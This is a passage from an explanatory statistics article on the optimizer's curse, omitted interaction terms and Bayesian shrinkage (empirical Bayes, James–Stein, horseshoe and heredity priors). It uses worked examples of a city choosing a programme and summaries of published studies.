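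- The least-squares slope is the average of t × value divided by the average of t².
- The average of t² is 1/3, and the average of t × value is 10 × (1 + t₀)/6.
- The slope is therefore 10 × (1 + t₀)/2. This is also the predicted value at t = 1, the top of the range.

Because the line always rises, the city chooses 20 hours, where the true value is zero. The predicted value there is more than half the true maximum, wherever the peak is.

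| Hours at the peak | Root-mean-square error of the line | Predicted value at 20 hours | True value at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 19.8 | 0.6 | 9.95 | 0 |

As the peak moves toward 20 hours, the line fits better on average and the disappointment grows. Regret is 10 in every row, because the best number of hours is worth 10 and the chosen number is worth nothing. Regret exceeds the disappointment, which cannot happen on average when estimates are unbiased. The top estimate is slightly below the value of the best option, so lowering it would not address the main problem, which is the poor choice of hours.

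More data cannot help, because the city already has unlimited data. Sample splitting doesn't help either. Analysts who use it choose an option with a model fitted to one part of the data, then estimate that option's value with a model fitted to another part. This guards against noise because the two parts have different random errors, but here both parts produce the same line and the same false prediction.

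The sudden drop is contrived, but with many features a single bad combination can have the same effect. Suppose each of ten components adds 1 point, except that a programme with all ten overwhelms the participants and is worth 0. An additive model fitted to the noiseless values of all 1,024 programmes explains 96% of their variance, yet it ranks the full programme first, with a predicted value of 9.9. With five components, the full programme's predicted value is 4.1, but the model explains only 48% of the variance, so the poor fit might serve as a warning.

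### Trading one bias for another

If omitted interactions cause the error, the city could add them back, but it may not have enough data to estimate them without further restrictions. Otwinowski and Plotkin studied this problem in simulations of genotypes with 20 sites, each in one of two states. They drew the coefficients at random, so they knew every genotype's true value and could compare it with a fitted model's prediction.

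In one simulation by Otwinowski and Plotkin, main effects accounted for two-thirds of the variance in true values, and pairwise interactions accounted for the rest. The fitted model had exactly these terms, with 211 coefficients including the intercept. They fitted it to 150, 200 or 250 random genotypes and tested it on 5,000 random ones.

With 250 genotypes, ordinary least squares gave unbiased predictions. With 150 or 200, there were fewer observations than coefficients, so the study used ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients and so pulls the estimates toward zero. This also pulled the predictions toward the average, making them too low for genotypes with high true values and too high for those with low true values. The bias was stronger with 150 genotypes than with 200.

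In another simulation, Otwinowski and Plotkin had plenty of data but fitted the wrong model. They sampled 5,000 genotypes without measurement noise and again fitted main effects and pairs, but three-way interactions now supplied up to half the variance. The predictions shifted toward the average just as before, even though the fit had no penalty. On average, a genotype's predicted distance from the mean is R² times its true distance, where R² is the share of the variance that the model explains. If three-way interactions supply half the variance, genotypes whose true value is 2 above the mean are predicted, on average, to be only about 1 above it.

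They then added the three-way interactions, which raised the number of coefficients to 1,351, and fitted the model to 800 genotypes. The model now had the correct form, which removed the omission bias, and its remaining bias was smaller than that of the pairs model. But 800 observations cannot determine 1,351 coefficients without a penalty, and the penalty caused some bias.

A two-step method could reduce both. LASSO first selects the terms by penalising the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Ordinary least squares then estimates the coefficients of the selected terms. This removed almost all the bias when each site's contribution depended on only two other sites. It worked less well when every group of three sites interacted, because LASSO left out terms that mattered. Otwinowski and Plotkin caution that the method does not improve the overall fit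 or the predictions for new genotypes, so the less biased model may be no better for choosing.

Misspecification is harder to notice when the data cover only similar options. Otwinowski and Plotkin simulated populations that evolved for 100 generations and fitted the pairs model to the genotypes present at the end. The model often predicted held-out members of the population very well, but its predictions were worse for genotypes one mutation away from the data and worse still for those two mutations away. Similarly, if a city had piloted only small variations on its existing programme, its model could fit those pilots well but predict poorly for anything new.

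### High true values and high estimates

It may seem to contradict the optimizer's curse that these models underestimate the best genotypes. But that result averages over genotypes with the same true value, while the curse depends on the average true value given the estimate. One model can show both effects:

true value = captured part + omitted part

estimate = captured part + estimation error

We measure all values from their average and assume the three parts are independent and normally distributed. The captured and omitted parts each have a variance of 0.5, and the estimation error has a variance of 0.25.

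- Genotypes with a true value of 2 have an average estimate of 1, because the model captures only half of the variance in true values.
- Genotypes with an estimate of 3 have an average true value of 2, because a third of the variance in the estimates is error.

The best genotypes therefore get estimates that are too low, and the genotypes with the highest estimates are still worth less than predicted.

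Without estimation error, a genotype with an estimate of 3 would be worth 3 on average, so omitted interactions that are unrelated to the estimates cause no disappointment by themselves. But they act as noise when the other coefficients are estimated. In the simulation with 5,000 genotypes and half the variance omitted, the formula p s²/N gives an error variance of about 0.02, which makes estimates about 4% too far from the average.

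Otwinowski and Plotkin show that the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with its predictions. This is true over all the options together, but the option ranked first can still have a large error. In the example with costs, the additive model's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions over the four programmes, yet the programme it ranks first is worth 1.5 less than predicted.

Leaving out interactions can also bias estimates away from the average. In one simulation, Otwinowski and Plotkin combined large negative main effects with positive three-way interactions. A model without the three-way terms overestimated the very highest values and underestimated the very lowest.

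### Models of human preference

Market researchers have long had to decide whether to include interactions in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much people value each feature of a product from their judgments of whole products. Hagerty's 1986 paper *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models* derives formulas for how well such models predict new judgments. Simpler models often predict an individual's preferences better even when a more complex model is true, because its extra coefficients are so noisy. But for market share, which matters more to managers, the true model is much more likely to predict better.

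Averaging over people probably explains the reversal. Suppose each person rates 32 programmes once, with s = 1, and everyone has the same interaction of 0.1. Leaving the interaction out gives a squared error of 0.01, which is less than the sampling variance of 1/32, or about 0.03, from estimating it. A model of one person's preferences is therefore better without it. Averaging the estimates of 100 people cuts the variance to about 0.0003, but the error from leaving the interaction out is the same for everyone and doesn't average away, so the averaged model is much better with it. A city choosing one programme for all its residents is closer to the market-share case.

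In their 1990 review, *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, Green and Srinivasan report that the average commercial study asked each person to judge 16 products with eight features at three levels each. Even without interactions, a model with a separate value for every level has 17 coefficients, one more than the number of judgments. They also report that adding interactions often lowered predictive accuracy, though they expect interactions to matter more for food, drinks, personal care products and visual design.

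According to the review, products that are worse than a rival in every respect tend to disappear from the market, so a remaining product that is better on one feature is usually worse on another. Additive models may predict poorly among such products when people use rules such as rejecting anything above a certain price. The review cites research by Johnson, Meyer and Ghose in which a few selected interaction terms were enough to approximate such rules.

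Current advice is similar. Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint analysis tools, tells users that main effects capture the vast majority of the variance in choices and that most studies don't need interactions if they estimate each person's preferences separately. Jerzak and colleagues include pairwise interactions but advise against looking for a single best candidate profile when there are far more possible profiles than respondents. They instead estimate how often each feature should appear in a set of good profiles. That may suit a party selecting many candidates, but the city has to fund one programme.

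In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) ran a much larger test, using about 15 million moral decisions from the Moral Machine. In this online experiment, participants decided which of two groups of pedestrians a driverless car should hit. The additive model had 22 coefficients: a value for each of 20 types of person or animal, and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They compared it with a neural network that had more than 3,000 parameters and could represent complicated interactions.

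With little training data, the additive model predicted new decisions better than the network did. With enough data, the network did slightly better, getting 76.8% of decisions right against the additive model's 75.6%. Agrawal and colleagues then added interactions to the additive model by hand, including a rule that favours humans over animals whatever the other circumstances, and it also reached 76.8%.

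The average gain was small, but some of the original additive model's errors were large. In one dilemma with 2,541 responses, the model predicted that about 70% of participants would choose to hit a particular side, but only 30% did. Errors like this occurred when the car could either hit a person crossing illegally or swerve into an animal crossing legally. The model added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and together they outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. It therefore predicted that most participants would save the animal, but most saved the person.

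Looking for missing interactions among the largest errors is also risky, because some of those errors may come from faulty data. In the dilemma where the additive model and the data differed most, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the people. The difference is far too large to be sampling error, so a fault in the data seems more likely than a real preference. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for gaps between the additive model and the network's predictions, which were less sensitive to oddities in a single dilemma.

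## How does Bayesian shrinkage correct the estimates?

Shrinkage pulls each estimate toward a value that was plausible before the data came in, moving noisy estimates further than precise ones. If the prior and the error model are right, the chosen option's true value equals its corrected estimate on average. Smith and Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse, proposed this remedy and called it "disciplined skepticism". With interaction terms, shrinkage can also lead to a better choice, because it can discount interactions more heavily than main effects.

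### A weighted average

Suppose that before the pilot, the city describes a programme's true value θ by a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². This is the prior. The programme's estimate y equals θ plus a normal error with variance σ², the sampling variance. The city wants the posterior mean, which is the average of θ given y:

- The prior density of θ is proportional to exp(−(θ − m)²/2τ²). The density of y given θ is proportional to exp(−(y − θ)²/2σ²).
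- By Bayes' theorem, the density of θ given y is proportional to the product of the two. The exponent is quadratic in θ, so this density is also normal, and its mean is where the exponent is highest.
- At that point the derivative is zero, so (m − θ)/τ² + (y − θ)/σ² = 0.

Solving for θ gives

posterior mean = m + w(y − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

In the saturated model, each programme's estimate has a sampling variance of 0.1. If the true values also have a variance of 0.1 around a mean of 5, the weight w is 0.5, and a programme estimated at 6 is worth 5.5 on average. With 40 ratings per programme instead of ten, the sampling variance would be 0.025, the weight 0.8 and the corrected value 5.8.

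### Why disappointment averages zero

The proof needs neither normal distributions nor any particular way of choosing:

- Fix the data. A rule that chooses on the basis of the data now always picks the same programme.
- The average true value of that programme, given the data, is its posterior mean by definition. If the city reports the posterior mean, its average disappointment given these data is zero.
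- This holds for every possible set of data, so the average over all of them is zero too.

The city could pick the programme with the highest posterior mean, the third-highest, or every programme above some threshold. No other rule based on the same data gives a higher expected true value or a lower expected regret than picking the highest.

For the city's 32 programmes, with independent true values and a weight of 0.5, the averages are:

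| | Average value |
|---|---|
| Highest rating | 5.93 |
| Corrected value of that programme | 5.46 |
| True value of that programme | 5.46 |
| True value of the best programme | 5.65 |

The correction reduces the expected disappointment from 0.46 to zero. The expected regret stays at 0.19, because the city picks the same programme either way. The corrected value is therefore 0.19 too low as an estimate of what the best programme is worth. Berman and colleagues note that, for a given regret, reducing one of these two errors increases the other. None of the corrections in their simulations did best on every measure, so they recommend choosing the method to suit the purpose.

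These averages are over repetitions that each draw new true values from the prior. They don't hold for every fixed set of true values. A programme whose true value is 6 has an average corrected value of 5.5, so the corrected estimates are no longer unbiased in the earlier sense.

The posterior must also be based on all the data used to make the choice. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, discuss this for companies that test product changes and launch the ones that do well. If each test is of a different change, and the effects of the changes are drawn from the prior, the ordinary posterior needs no adjustment for selection. But if a company tests one change several times and estimates its effect only from the tests that passed, it will overestimate the effect even with the right prior, because it has ignored the information in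 the failed tests.

Mudd and colleagues checked the favourable case by simulating 10,000 experiments with effects from a known normal distribution. Among the experiments with statistically significant gains, the raw estimates were too high on average. The errors of the posterior means were centred on zero, whatever the selection threshold.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every option has the same prior mean and the same weight, shrinkage reduces the gaps between estimates but doesn't change their order. The city would lower its forecast but still fund the same programme.

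Weights differ when some options have more data than others. In the unbalanced pilot described earlier, half the programmes had 19 ratings and half had one. With the same prior as above, their weights are 0.66 and 0.09. A programme with a single rating of 7 has a corrected value of 5.18, slightly below the 5.20 of a programme whose 19 ratings average 5.3.

In a balanced design, the estimates for all bundles are equally noisy, but the shrinkage weights can still differ between coefficients. With normal noise and independent priors, the city can shrink each coefficient separately and add up the results.

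Suppose the prior variance is four times the sampling variance for main effects and a quarter of it for interactions. The weights are then 4/5 = 0.8 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Take two bundles, with values measured from the average of all bundles:

| | Main effects | Interactions | Total before shrinkage | Total after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 |
| Bundle B | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.116 |

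Bundle B leads by 0.08 before shrinkage, and A leads by 0.044 afterwards. Most of B's estimated value comes from interactions, whose estimates are mostly noise under this prior. Applying the same weight to every estimate would keep B ahead, however small the weight. With the weight for main effects at 0.8, A overtakes B only if the weight for interactions is below 0.44.

Leaving interactions out gives them a weight of 0, and ordinary least squares gives them a weight of 1. On average, the correct weight does better than either. The next table shows the expected squared error in one coefficient, as a multiple of the sampling variance.

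| | Left out | Least squares | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Interaction | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |

For a single interaction, shrinking the estimate is only a little better than leaving the interaction out. But a bundle's value depends on many interactions, so the gains add up. Suppose the city is deciding whether to add childcare to a programme, which depends on one main effect and 15 interactions. With the same priors, the city makes the right decision 69% of the time using least squares on the saturated model, 72% using the additive model, and 75% using the shrunken coefficients.

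### Learning the prior from the data

The city needs to know the prior variance, τ², and can estimate it from the coefficient estimates. If the true coefficients of one order average zero, the average squared estimate is τ² + σ², where τ² comes from the true coefficients and σ² from the errors. The city knows σ² from the spread of ratings within programmes, so it can subtract σ² to get τ².

Suppose the squares of the 26 estimated interactions average 1.25σ². The estimated prior variance is then 0.25σ², and the weight is 0.2. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the prior comes from the same data it corrects.

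Twenty-six coefficients are not many for estimating a prior variance. Even if the true prior variance is 0.25, the average squared estimate has a standard deviation of 0.35. It will fall below 1 about a quarter of the time, which would suggest that there are no interactions. The prior variance of the five main effects is even harder to estimate, and there is only one fifth-order term.

A hierarchical model deals with this uncertainty by treating τ² as another unknown with its own prior. It averages the corrections over all plausible values of τ² instead of relying on a single estimate. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical models. So did Gelman, Rogard and Lu in the 2007 paper *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, which Gelman says they wrote independently.

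Options may also belong to groups with different priors. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) applies empirical Bayes to public policies and gives each policy type its own prior location and scale. Estimates for an unusually promising type then shrink toward a higher value, which can also change the ranking.

**James–Stein.** In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein published a rule that needs no prior. For n estimates with the same known sampling variance, it multiplies each by

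1 − (n − 2)σ²/(sum of squared estimates)

The rule closely matches the empirical Bayes weight. If the true values come from a normal prior with mean zero, the sum of squares divided by τ² + σ² has a chi-squared distribution, and the reciprocal of that ratio averages 1/(n − 2). The subtracted term therefore averages σ²/(τ² + σ²), which is 1 − w. For the 26 interactions above, the sum of squares is 32.5 and the multiplier is 1 − 24/32.5, or 0.26.

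James and Stein proved that with three or more estimates and normal errors, their rule has a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. This guarantee applies only to the total, so if one interaction is very large and the rest are zero, the rule can make the estimate of the large one less accurate while improving the others. The option ranked first can also still fall short of its estimated value on average.

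**Tweedie's formula**, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, works for a prior of any shape as long as the errors are normal. Let f(y) be the density of the estimates across all options, and g(θ) the prior density of the true values.

- The density f(y) is the integral over θ of g(θ) times the normal density of y given θ.
- Differentiating that normal density with respect to y multiplies it by (θ − y)/σ².
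- So f′(y) equals f(y) times the average of (θ − y)/σ² given y.

Rearranging gives

posterior mean = y + σ² × f′(y)/f(y)

The formula no longer contains the prior, so the analyst needs only the density f of the estimates and its slope f′. Suppose the sampling variance is 0.1 and, near a rating of 6, the density halves with every extra 0.2 points. Then f′/f is about −3.5, the correction is 0.1 × −3.5 = −0.35, and a programme rated 6 is worth 5.65 on average.

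The top of a ranking contains few estimates, so the slope is hard to measure where it matters most. The formula therefore suits an organization with thousands of past experiments better than a city with 32 programmes. It also implies that when options share a prior and a sampling variance, the posterior mean always rises with the estimate, so shrinkage cannot change the ranking, whatever the prior's shape.

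### Smaller variances at higher orders

Suppose the typical size of a coefficient halves with each order, in line with the hierarchy that designers of experiments expect. The prior variance then falls by a factor of four each time. Starting from four times the sampling variance for main effects, the city's weights would be:

| Order | Number of terms | Prior variance ÷ sampling variance | Weight |
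|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/16 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/64 | 0.02 |

After shrinkage, each coefficient has an expected squared error of w times the sampling variance. The weights add up to 12.3, counting the intercept as 1. The error in a programme's value is therefore as large as the sampling error of a model with about 12 coefficients, even though all 32 are still in the formula. The standard deviation of this error is 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the saturated model under least squares. It is 0.24 for both the additive model and the pairs model, including the error from the terms they leave out.

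As the city collects more ratings, the sampling variance falls and the weights of the higher-order terms rise automatically, so the city doesn't need to set a cut-off between orders.

### The horseshoe prior

A single prior variance for all pairs is a poor fit if most interactions are close to zero and a few are large. The weight will be too high for the negligible ones and too low for the rest. The horseshoe prior gives every coefficient its own scale:

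prior standard deviation of coefficient k = s × (overall scale) × (scale of k)

Each scale has a half-Cauchy distribution, in which small values are common but very large ones are possible. If the overall scale makes the typical prior variance equal to the sampling variance, the resulting weights cluster near 0 and 1, with about 20% below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. A plot of their distribution is shaped like a horseshoe. The data then indicate which coefficients should probably have weights near 0 and which should have weights near 1.

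Baptista and Poloczek use this prior in an algorithm called BOCS, which searches for the best bundle when each evaluation is expensive. Every coefficient in their pairs model has the same prior, whatever its order. BOCS repeats four steps:

- It calculates the posterior distribution of the coefficients from the bundles evaluated so far.
- It draws one random set of coefficients from that distribution.
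- It looks for the bundle with the highest value under those coefficients.
- It evaluates that bundle and adds the result to the data.

In one test, the algorithms had to simplify a network of 24 links while changing its behaviour as little as possible. A pairs model for 24 features has 301 coefficients, but BOCS had only 20 starting evaluations followed by 150 more. The table shows the average loss of the best network found, where lower is better, with no penalty for the number of links.

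| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Pairs model with unshrunk coefficients | 1.19 |
| Simulated annealing, a random search without a value model | 0.21 |
| BOCS with simulated annealing as its search step | 0.19 |
| BOCS with semidefinite programming as its search step | 0.11 |

The version with unshrunk coefficients and the BOCS version that had a loss of 0.19 used the same simulated annealing, so the difference between them comes from how they treat the coefficients. But shrinkage may not explain all of that difference. Baptista and Poloczek stress that random draws from the posterior make BOCS try combinations whose values are uncertain, whereas the unshrunk version kept exploiting its current best estimate and got stuck.

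On the network problem, the horseshoe prior also predicted the values of new bundles with lower error than either unshrunk coefficients or a Bayesian regression with a normal prior. On a smaller problem with ten features, it was about as accurate as the normal prior. On an aircraft design problem, all the regression methods predicted about equally well. Simulated annealing without a value model found the best solutions to that problem, and those from BOCS were nearly as good.

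On the aircraft problem, BOCS did better with the pairs model at first and with the third-order model once it had more data. One would expect this from a prior that treats a triple as no less likely to matter than a main effect, but Baptista and Poloczek did not test a prior that varied by order.

*Optimizing Server Locations for Stochastic Emergency Service Systems* (Hua, Swersey and colleagues, 2025) applied the same prior to placing nine ambulances among 17 stations in St. Paul, Minnesota, to minimise the average response time. Pairs matter because the value of an ambulance at one station depends on whether a neighbouring ambulance is likely to be free.

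The researchers evaluated all 24,310 possible ambulance placements with a queueing model to find the true optimum, 5.86 minutes. Their horseshoe method found this optimum within 80 evaluations in every run. A standard method that assumes every ambulance is always available gave 6.01 minutes. The gap between the two methods grew as the simulated system got busier, reaching 0.67 minutes at the highest load.

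Hua and colleagues report that BOCS got stuck on their largest artificial problem, with 30 ambulances and 50 stations, while their own method kept improving. Both methods use the horseshoe prior with pairwise terms, so the difference probably comes from the search step. They also tried a model that shrinks toward the standard method's predictions instead of toward a constant, and it too found the St. Paul optimum. A city could similarly use an additive model, or an expert's forecasts, as its prior mean.

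### Heredity as a prior

The horseshoe prior judges each interaction separately, without regard to the main effects of its features. In *The Kernel Interaction Trick*, Agrawal and colleagues connect them by giving each feature i a scale κᵢ, which its main effect and its interactions share:

prior variance of main effect i = η₁²κᵢ²

prior variance of the interaction of i and j = η₂²κᵢ²κⱼ²

The separate factors η₁ and η₂ let interactions be generally smaller than main effects. The κ terms favour heredity, since an interaction can be large only if both of its features have large scales. Suppose κ is 1 for coaching and childcare and 0.1 for the travel pass, and η₂² equals the sampling variance. The weight is then 0.5 for the coaching–childcare interaction and 0.01 for the interaction of coaching and the travel pass.

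With 500 features there are about 125,000 pairs of features, and fitting them one by one would be slow. However, the calculations use only the similarity between any two observations. Squaring a sum over n features produces the product of every pair, so one sum of n terms replaces computing n(n − 1)/2 products separately.

Agrawal and colleagues compared their method with two versions of LASSO, one that treats all pairs alike and one that enforces heredity. They generated 36 artificial data sets with 50 to 500 features and 50 to 200 observations. Their method estimated the coefficients more accurately in most of the data sets, and it generally selected fewer false effects.

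For a more realistic test, they took the features from a real data set on residential buildings and simulated the outcomes. Five main effects and ten interactions were real:

| Method | Main effects found (false ones) | Interactions found (false ones) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity prior | 3 (0) | 3 (0) | 7.1 |
| LASSO, all pairs alike | 2 (5) | 3 (21) | 14.3 |
| LASSO with heredity | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 9.3 |

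The heredity prior avoided all the false effects but still missed seven of the ten real interactions. The test also favored this prior, because the real interactions were exactly the pairs among the five features with main effects.

Another test used the real fuel consumption of 398 cars. Agrawal and colleagues added 200 features of pure noise to the six original ones. Their method selected no interactions involving noise, while the ordinary LASSO selected 78 and the LASSO with heredity selected 38. But none of these tests of interaction priors compared a chosen bundle's predicted value with its true value, so they don't measure disappointment directly.

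### Shrinkage for experiments at Meta

Mudd and colleagues all work at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and they designed their method, Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, for platforms that run thousands of experiments at once. Each experiment gives an estimate of the effect of one change, with no interaction terms between changes. The method learns a typical prior variance τ² from past experiments and uses a prior mean of zero. It then adjusts the prior variance for each experiment, using that experiment's own estimate y:

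adjusted prior variance = (y² + τ²)/4

A large estimate therefore gets a larger prior variance and shrinks by a smaller proportion. With τ² and σ² both equal to 1, the corrected values are:

| Estimate | Common weight of 0.5 | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.62 |

Hybrid shrinkage avoids shrinking rare, very large effects too much when they would be almost impossible under a normal prior. But it uses the same estimate to set the prior and to update it, so the result is not a true posterior mean and the proof of zero disappointment doesn't apply. In simulations where the normal prior was exactly right, the common weight was more accurate than hybrid shrinkage. When very large effects were much more common than the prior implied, the common weight could be less accurate than no correction, and hybrid shrinkage was more accurate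 than either.

Mudd and colleagues then tested the method on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. They used the result of each repeat as a stand-in for the true effect.

| Method | Average absolute error (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 |
| Common weight | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

Hybrid shrinkage reduced the average error by 21%, and the common weight reduced it by 12%. No method could have reduced the error to zero, because the repeats are also noisy. These figures measure accuracy over the whole collection, whereas the curse concerns the few experiments with the best results. Mudd and colleagues report that the common weight shrank the estimates for those experiments too far.

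The developers also evaluated the method themselves. They published code for their simulations, but the 167 experiments come from Meta's internal platform. An appendix explains how a company could add the method to an existing system by estimating the prior offline from past experiments and showing staff the corrected effects instead of the raw ones. It presents this as a recommended design, so it is unclear how many of Meta's launch decisions rely on it.

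## When does shrinkage fail?

Shrinkage removes the average disappointment only if the prior and the error model are both right. If either is wrong, the corrected estimates can still be too high or become too low, and sometimes the city picks a worse programme as a result. The city can detect only some of these mistakes from its own ratings.

### A prior that is too wide or too narrow

Let w be the weight that the city uses and w* the right one, calculated from the actual variances. For a programme with estimate y, the city reports m + w(y − m), while the average true value is m + w*(y − m). Subtracting one from the other gives

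remaining disappointment = (w − w*) × (y − m)

In the saturated model, the right weight was 0.5 and the top rating averaged 5.93, which is 0.93 above the prior mean. Suppose the city thinks the standard deviation of true values is 0.63, twice the actual 0.32. Its weight is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the remaining disappointment is (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.93, or about 0.28.

| Assumed standard deviation of true values | Weight | Remaining disappointment |
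|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.2 | −0.28 |
| 0.32 (correct) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.46 |

A negative figure means the programme is worth more than estimated, but underestimating it can still lead to a worse choice. If the city already runs a programme that it knows is worth 5.3, a weight of 0.2 would make it value the top pilot programme at only 5.19. It would then keep its existing programme, even though the pilot programme is worth 5.46 on average.

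According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, priors that are too wide are the more common mistake. People tend to express ignorance by choosing a prior that covers a wider range than the true values do, so shrinkage removes only some of the bias.

A wrong width can also change the ranking if it affects some coefficients more than others. In the earlier example, weights of 0.8 for main effects and 0.2 for interactions gave bundles A and B corrected values of 0.16 and 0.116. If the city gave interactions a weight of 0.5, it would value B at 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.17 and choose it over A. On average, B would then be worth 0.054 less than the city expected and 0.044 less than A.

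The usual reply is to estimate the prior's width from the data. If the right weight is 0.5, the 32 average ratings should have a variance of about 0.2, whereas a weight of 0.8 implies a variance of 0.5. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference with 32 programmes, so the city could rule out the wider prior. If it used the James–Stein rule to shrink the ratings toward their average, the remaining disappointment would be only about 0.015. This approach works less well for small groups of coefficients, such as the five main effects.

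Estimating the prior's width also requires the right sampling variance. Suppose the raters of each programme discuss it beforehand, so that ten ratings contain only as much information as five independent ones. The sampling variance is then 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the right weight is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The average ratings have a variance of 0.3, so a city that still believes the sampling variance is 0.1 would attribute the other 0.2 to real differences and use a weight of 0.67. Its top programme would then fall short of its shrunken estimate by 0.38 on average, about half the shortfall with no correction. Learning the prior from the data makes things worse here, since the shortfall would be 0.19 if the city kept its original weight of 0.5.

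### Features that occur together in the data

Shrinkage can also suggest a benefit that doesn't exist when two features nearly always occur together. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin work through a case in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. An agency places refugees in one of two towns, A and B. Let t be 1 for town B and 0 for town A, and let x measure some characteristic of the refugee, such as education, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is

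outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx

The true coefficients are (0, b, 0), where b is positive. Refugees with a higher x do better, but by the same amount in both towns, so the agency can't improve the average outcome by placing people differently. In the past, it has sent nearly everyone to town B.

- For a refugee in B, t is 1 and tx equals x. Nearly all the data therefore show only that β₂ + β₃ = b, and reveal almost nothing about how b divides between the two coefficients.
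- Assigning all of b to x adds b² to the sum of squared coefficients, which ridge regression penalises, but an even split adds only b²/4 + b²/4 = b²/2. The estimates are therefore close to (0, b/2, b/2).
- The fitted model predicts an outcome of bx in B and bx/2 in A. It implies that refugees with a positive x should go to B and those with a negative x to A.
- The positive values of x contribute 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, to its average, and the negative values contribute −0.4. The predicted average outcome of the new policy is therefore 0.4b − 0.2b = 0.2b, or exactly b/(2√(2π)).

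Sending everyone to B gives an average outcome of zero, so the claimed gain from targeting is 0.2b, but the true gain is zero. The model has the correct form, and it predicts well for the refugees in the data because so few of them went to A. If the agency refitted the model to new data, it would get nearly the same split and the same false gain.

Ridge regression gives the same estimates as a normal prior with a mean of zero and the same variance for every coefficient. Under this prior, (0, 0, b) and (0, b, 0) are equally plausible. If (0, 0, b) were the truth, x would matter only in B, and the same policy would bring a real gain of 0.4b, twice the claimed gain. Refugees with a positive x would contribute 0.4b in B, and the others would contribute nothing in A instead of −0.4b in B.

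The claimed gain of 0.2b is therefore the average of the two cases. It is also right on average over every possible split, because the true gain is always 0.4β₃ and β₃ averages b/2 given the data. Bastani and colleagues have shown that ridge regression can fail badly for one particular truth. This is consistent with the earlier proof, because shrinkage makes the estimates right on average over the prior, but not for each possible truth.

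Someone who expects interactions to be smaller than main effects should not treat the two cases as equally plausible. If the prior variances are v₁ for β₂ and v₂ for β₃, the average of β₃ given their sum is b × v₂/(v₁ + v₂). The claimed gain changes accordingly:

| Prior variance of the interaction ÷ that of the main effect | Claimed gain | True gain if only x matters | True gain if only tx matters |
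|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20b | 0 | 0.40b |
| 1/4 | 0.08b | 0 | 0.40b |
| 1/16 | 0.02b | 0 | 0.40b |

Such a prior reduces the false gain in the table by a factor of up to eight, but it also undervalues targeting by more if the interaction is real. All three priors lead to the same recommended placements, and the decisions differ only if targeting has a cost. If it costs 0.1b per refugee, only an agency that uses the first prior would go ahead with targeting.

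The agency could also see from the full posterior distribution that the data don't settle the question. Under the equal-variance prior, if b is of typical size, the gain has a posterior mean of 0.2b and a standard deviation of 0.2b. Refitting the model to new samples does not reveal this uncertainty, because refitting measures only how much the estimates vary, and the penalty keeps them stable.

**How long the false gain lasts.** Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this bias disappears with enough data if the model has the correct form. But they prove that the false gain can stay above about 0.13b even as the sample grows and the prediction error falls to zero. In their proof, the share of refugees sent to A falls as the sample grows, but the number sent there rises. For the result to hold with 95% probability, the proof requires at least a million refugees, about 15,000 of them in A.

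Data on 15,000 people would be more than enough to learn how x affects outcomes in A. The false gain persists because the proof uses a penalty so heavy that it would correspond to a prior that keeps narrowing as data accumulate. The evidence from A would eventually outweigh a fixed prior. The proof is therefore a stronger argument against excessive penalties than against Bayesian shrinkage.

In practice, an agency may have only a few refugees in A. The best remedy is to send more people there at random. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as in the example, 25 refugees would be enough to estimate the effect of x in A with a standard error of about 0.2.

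Methods without an explicit penalty can create the same problem. Bastani and colleagues point out that random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, also pull uncertain estimates toward zero. The resulting errors are largest for rare treatments and unusual people, where a search for the best policy can select for them.

### Interactions that the model leaves out

An additive model implicitly assigns every interaction a prior variance of zero. The weight on each interaction then stays at zero no matter how much data the city collects, and changing the weights on the main effects cannot make up for it.

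In the earlier example, coaching and childcare bring 6 points together and nothing separately, and they cost 4 and 1 points. Suppose the city multiplies both main effects in its additive model by a weight w. The predicted values after costs are:

| Programme | Prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 − 3w | 0 |
| Coaching only | −2.5 | −4 |
| Childcare only | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both | 3w − 3.5 | 1 |

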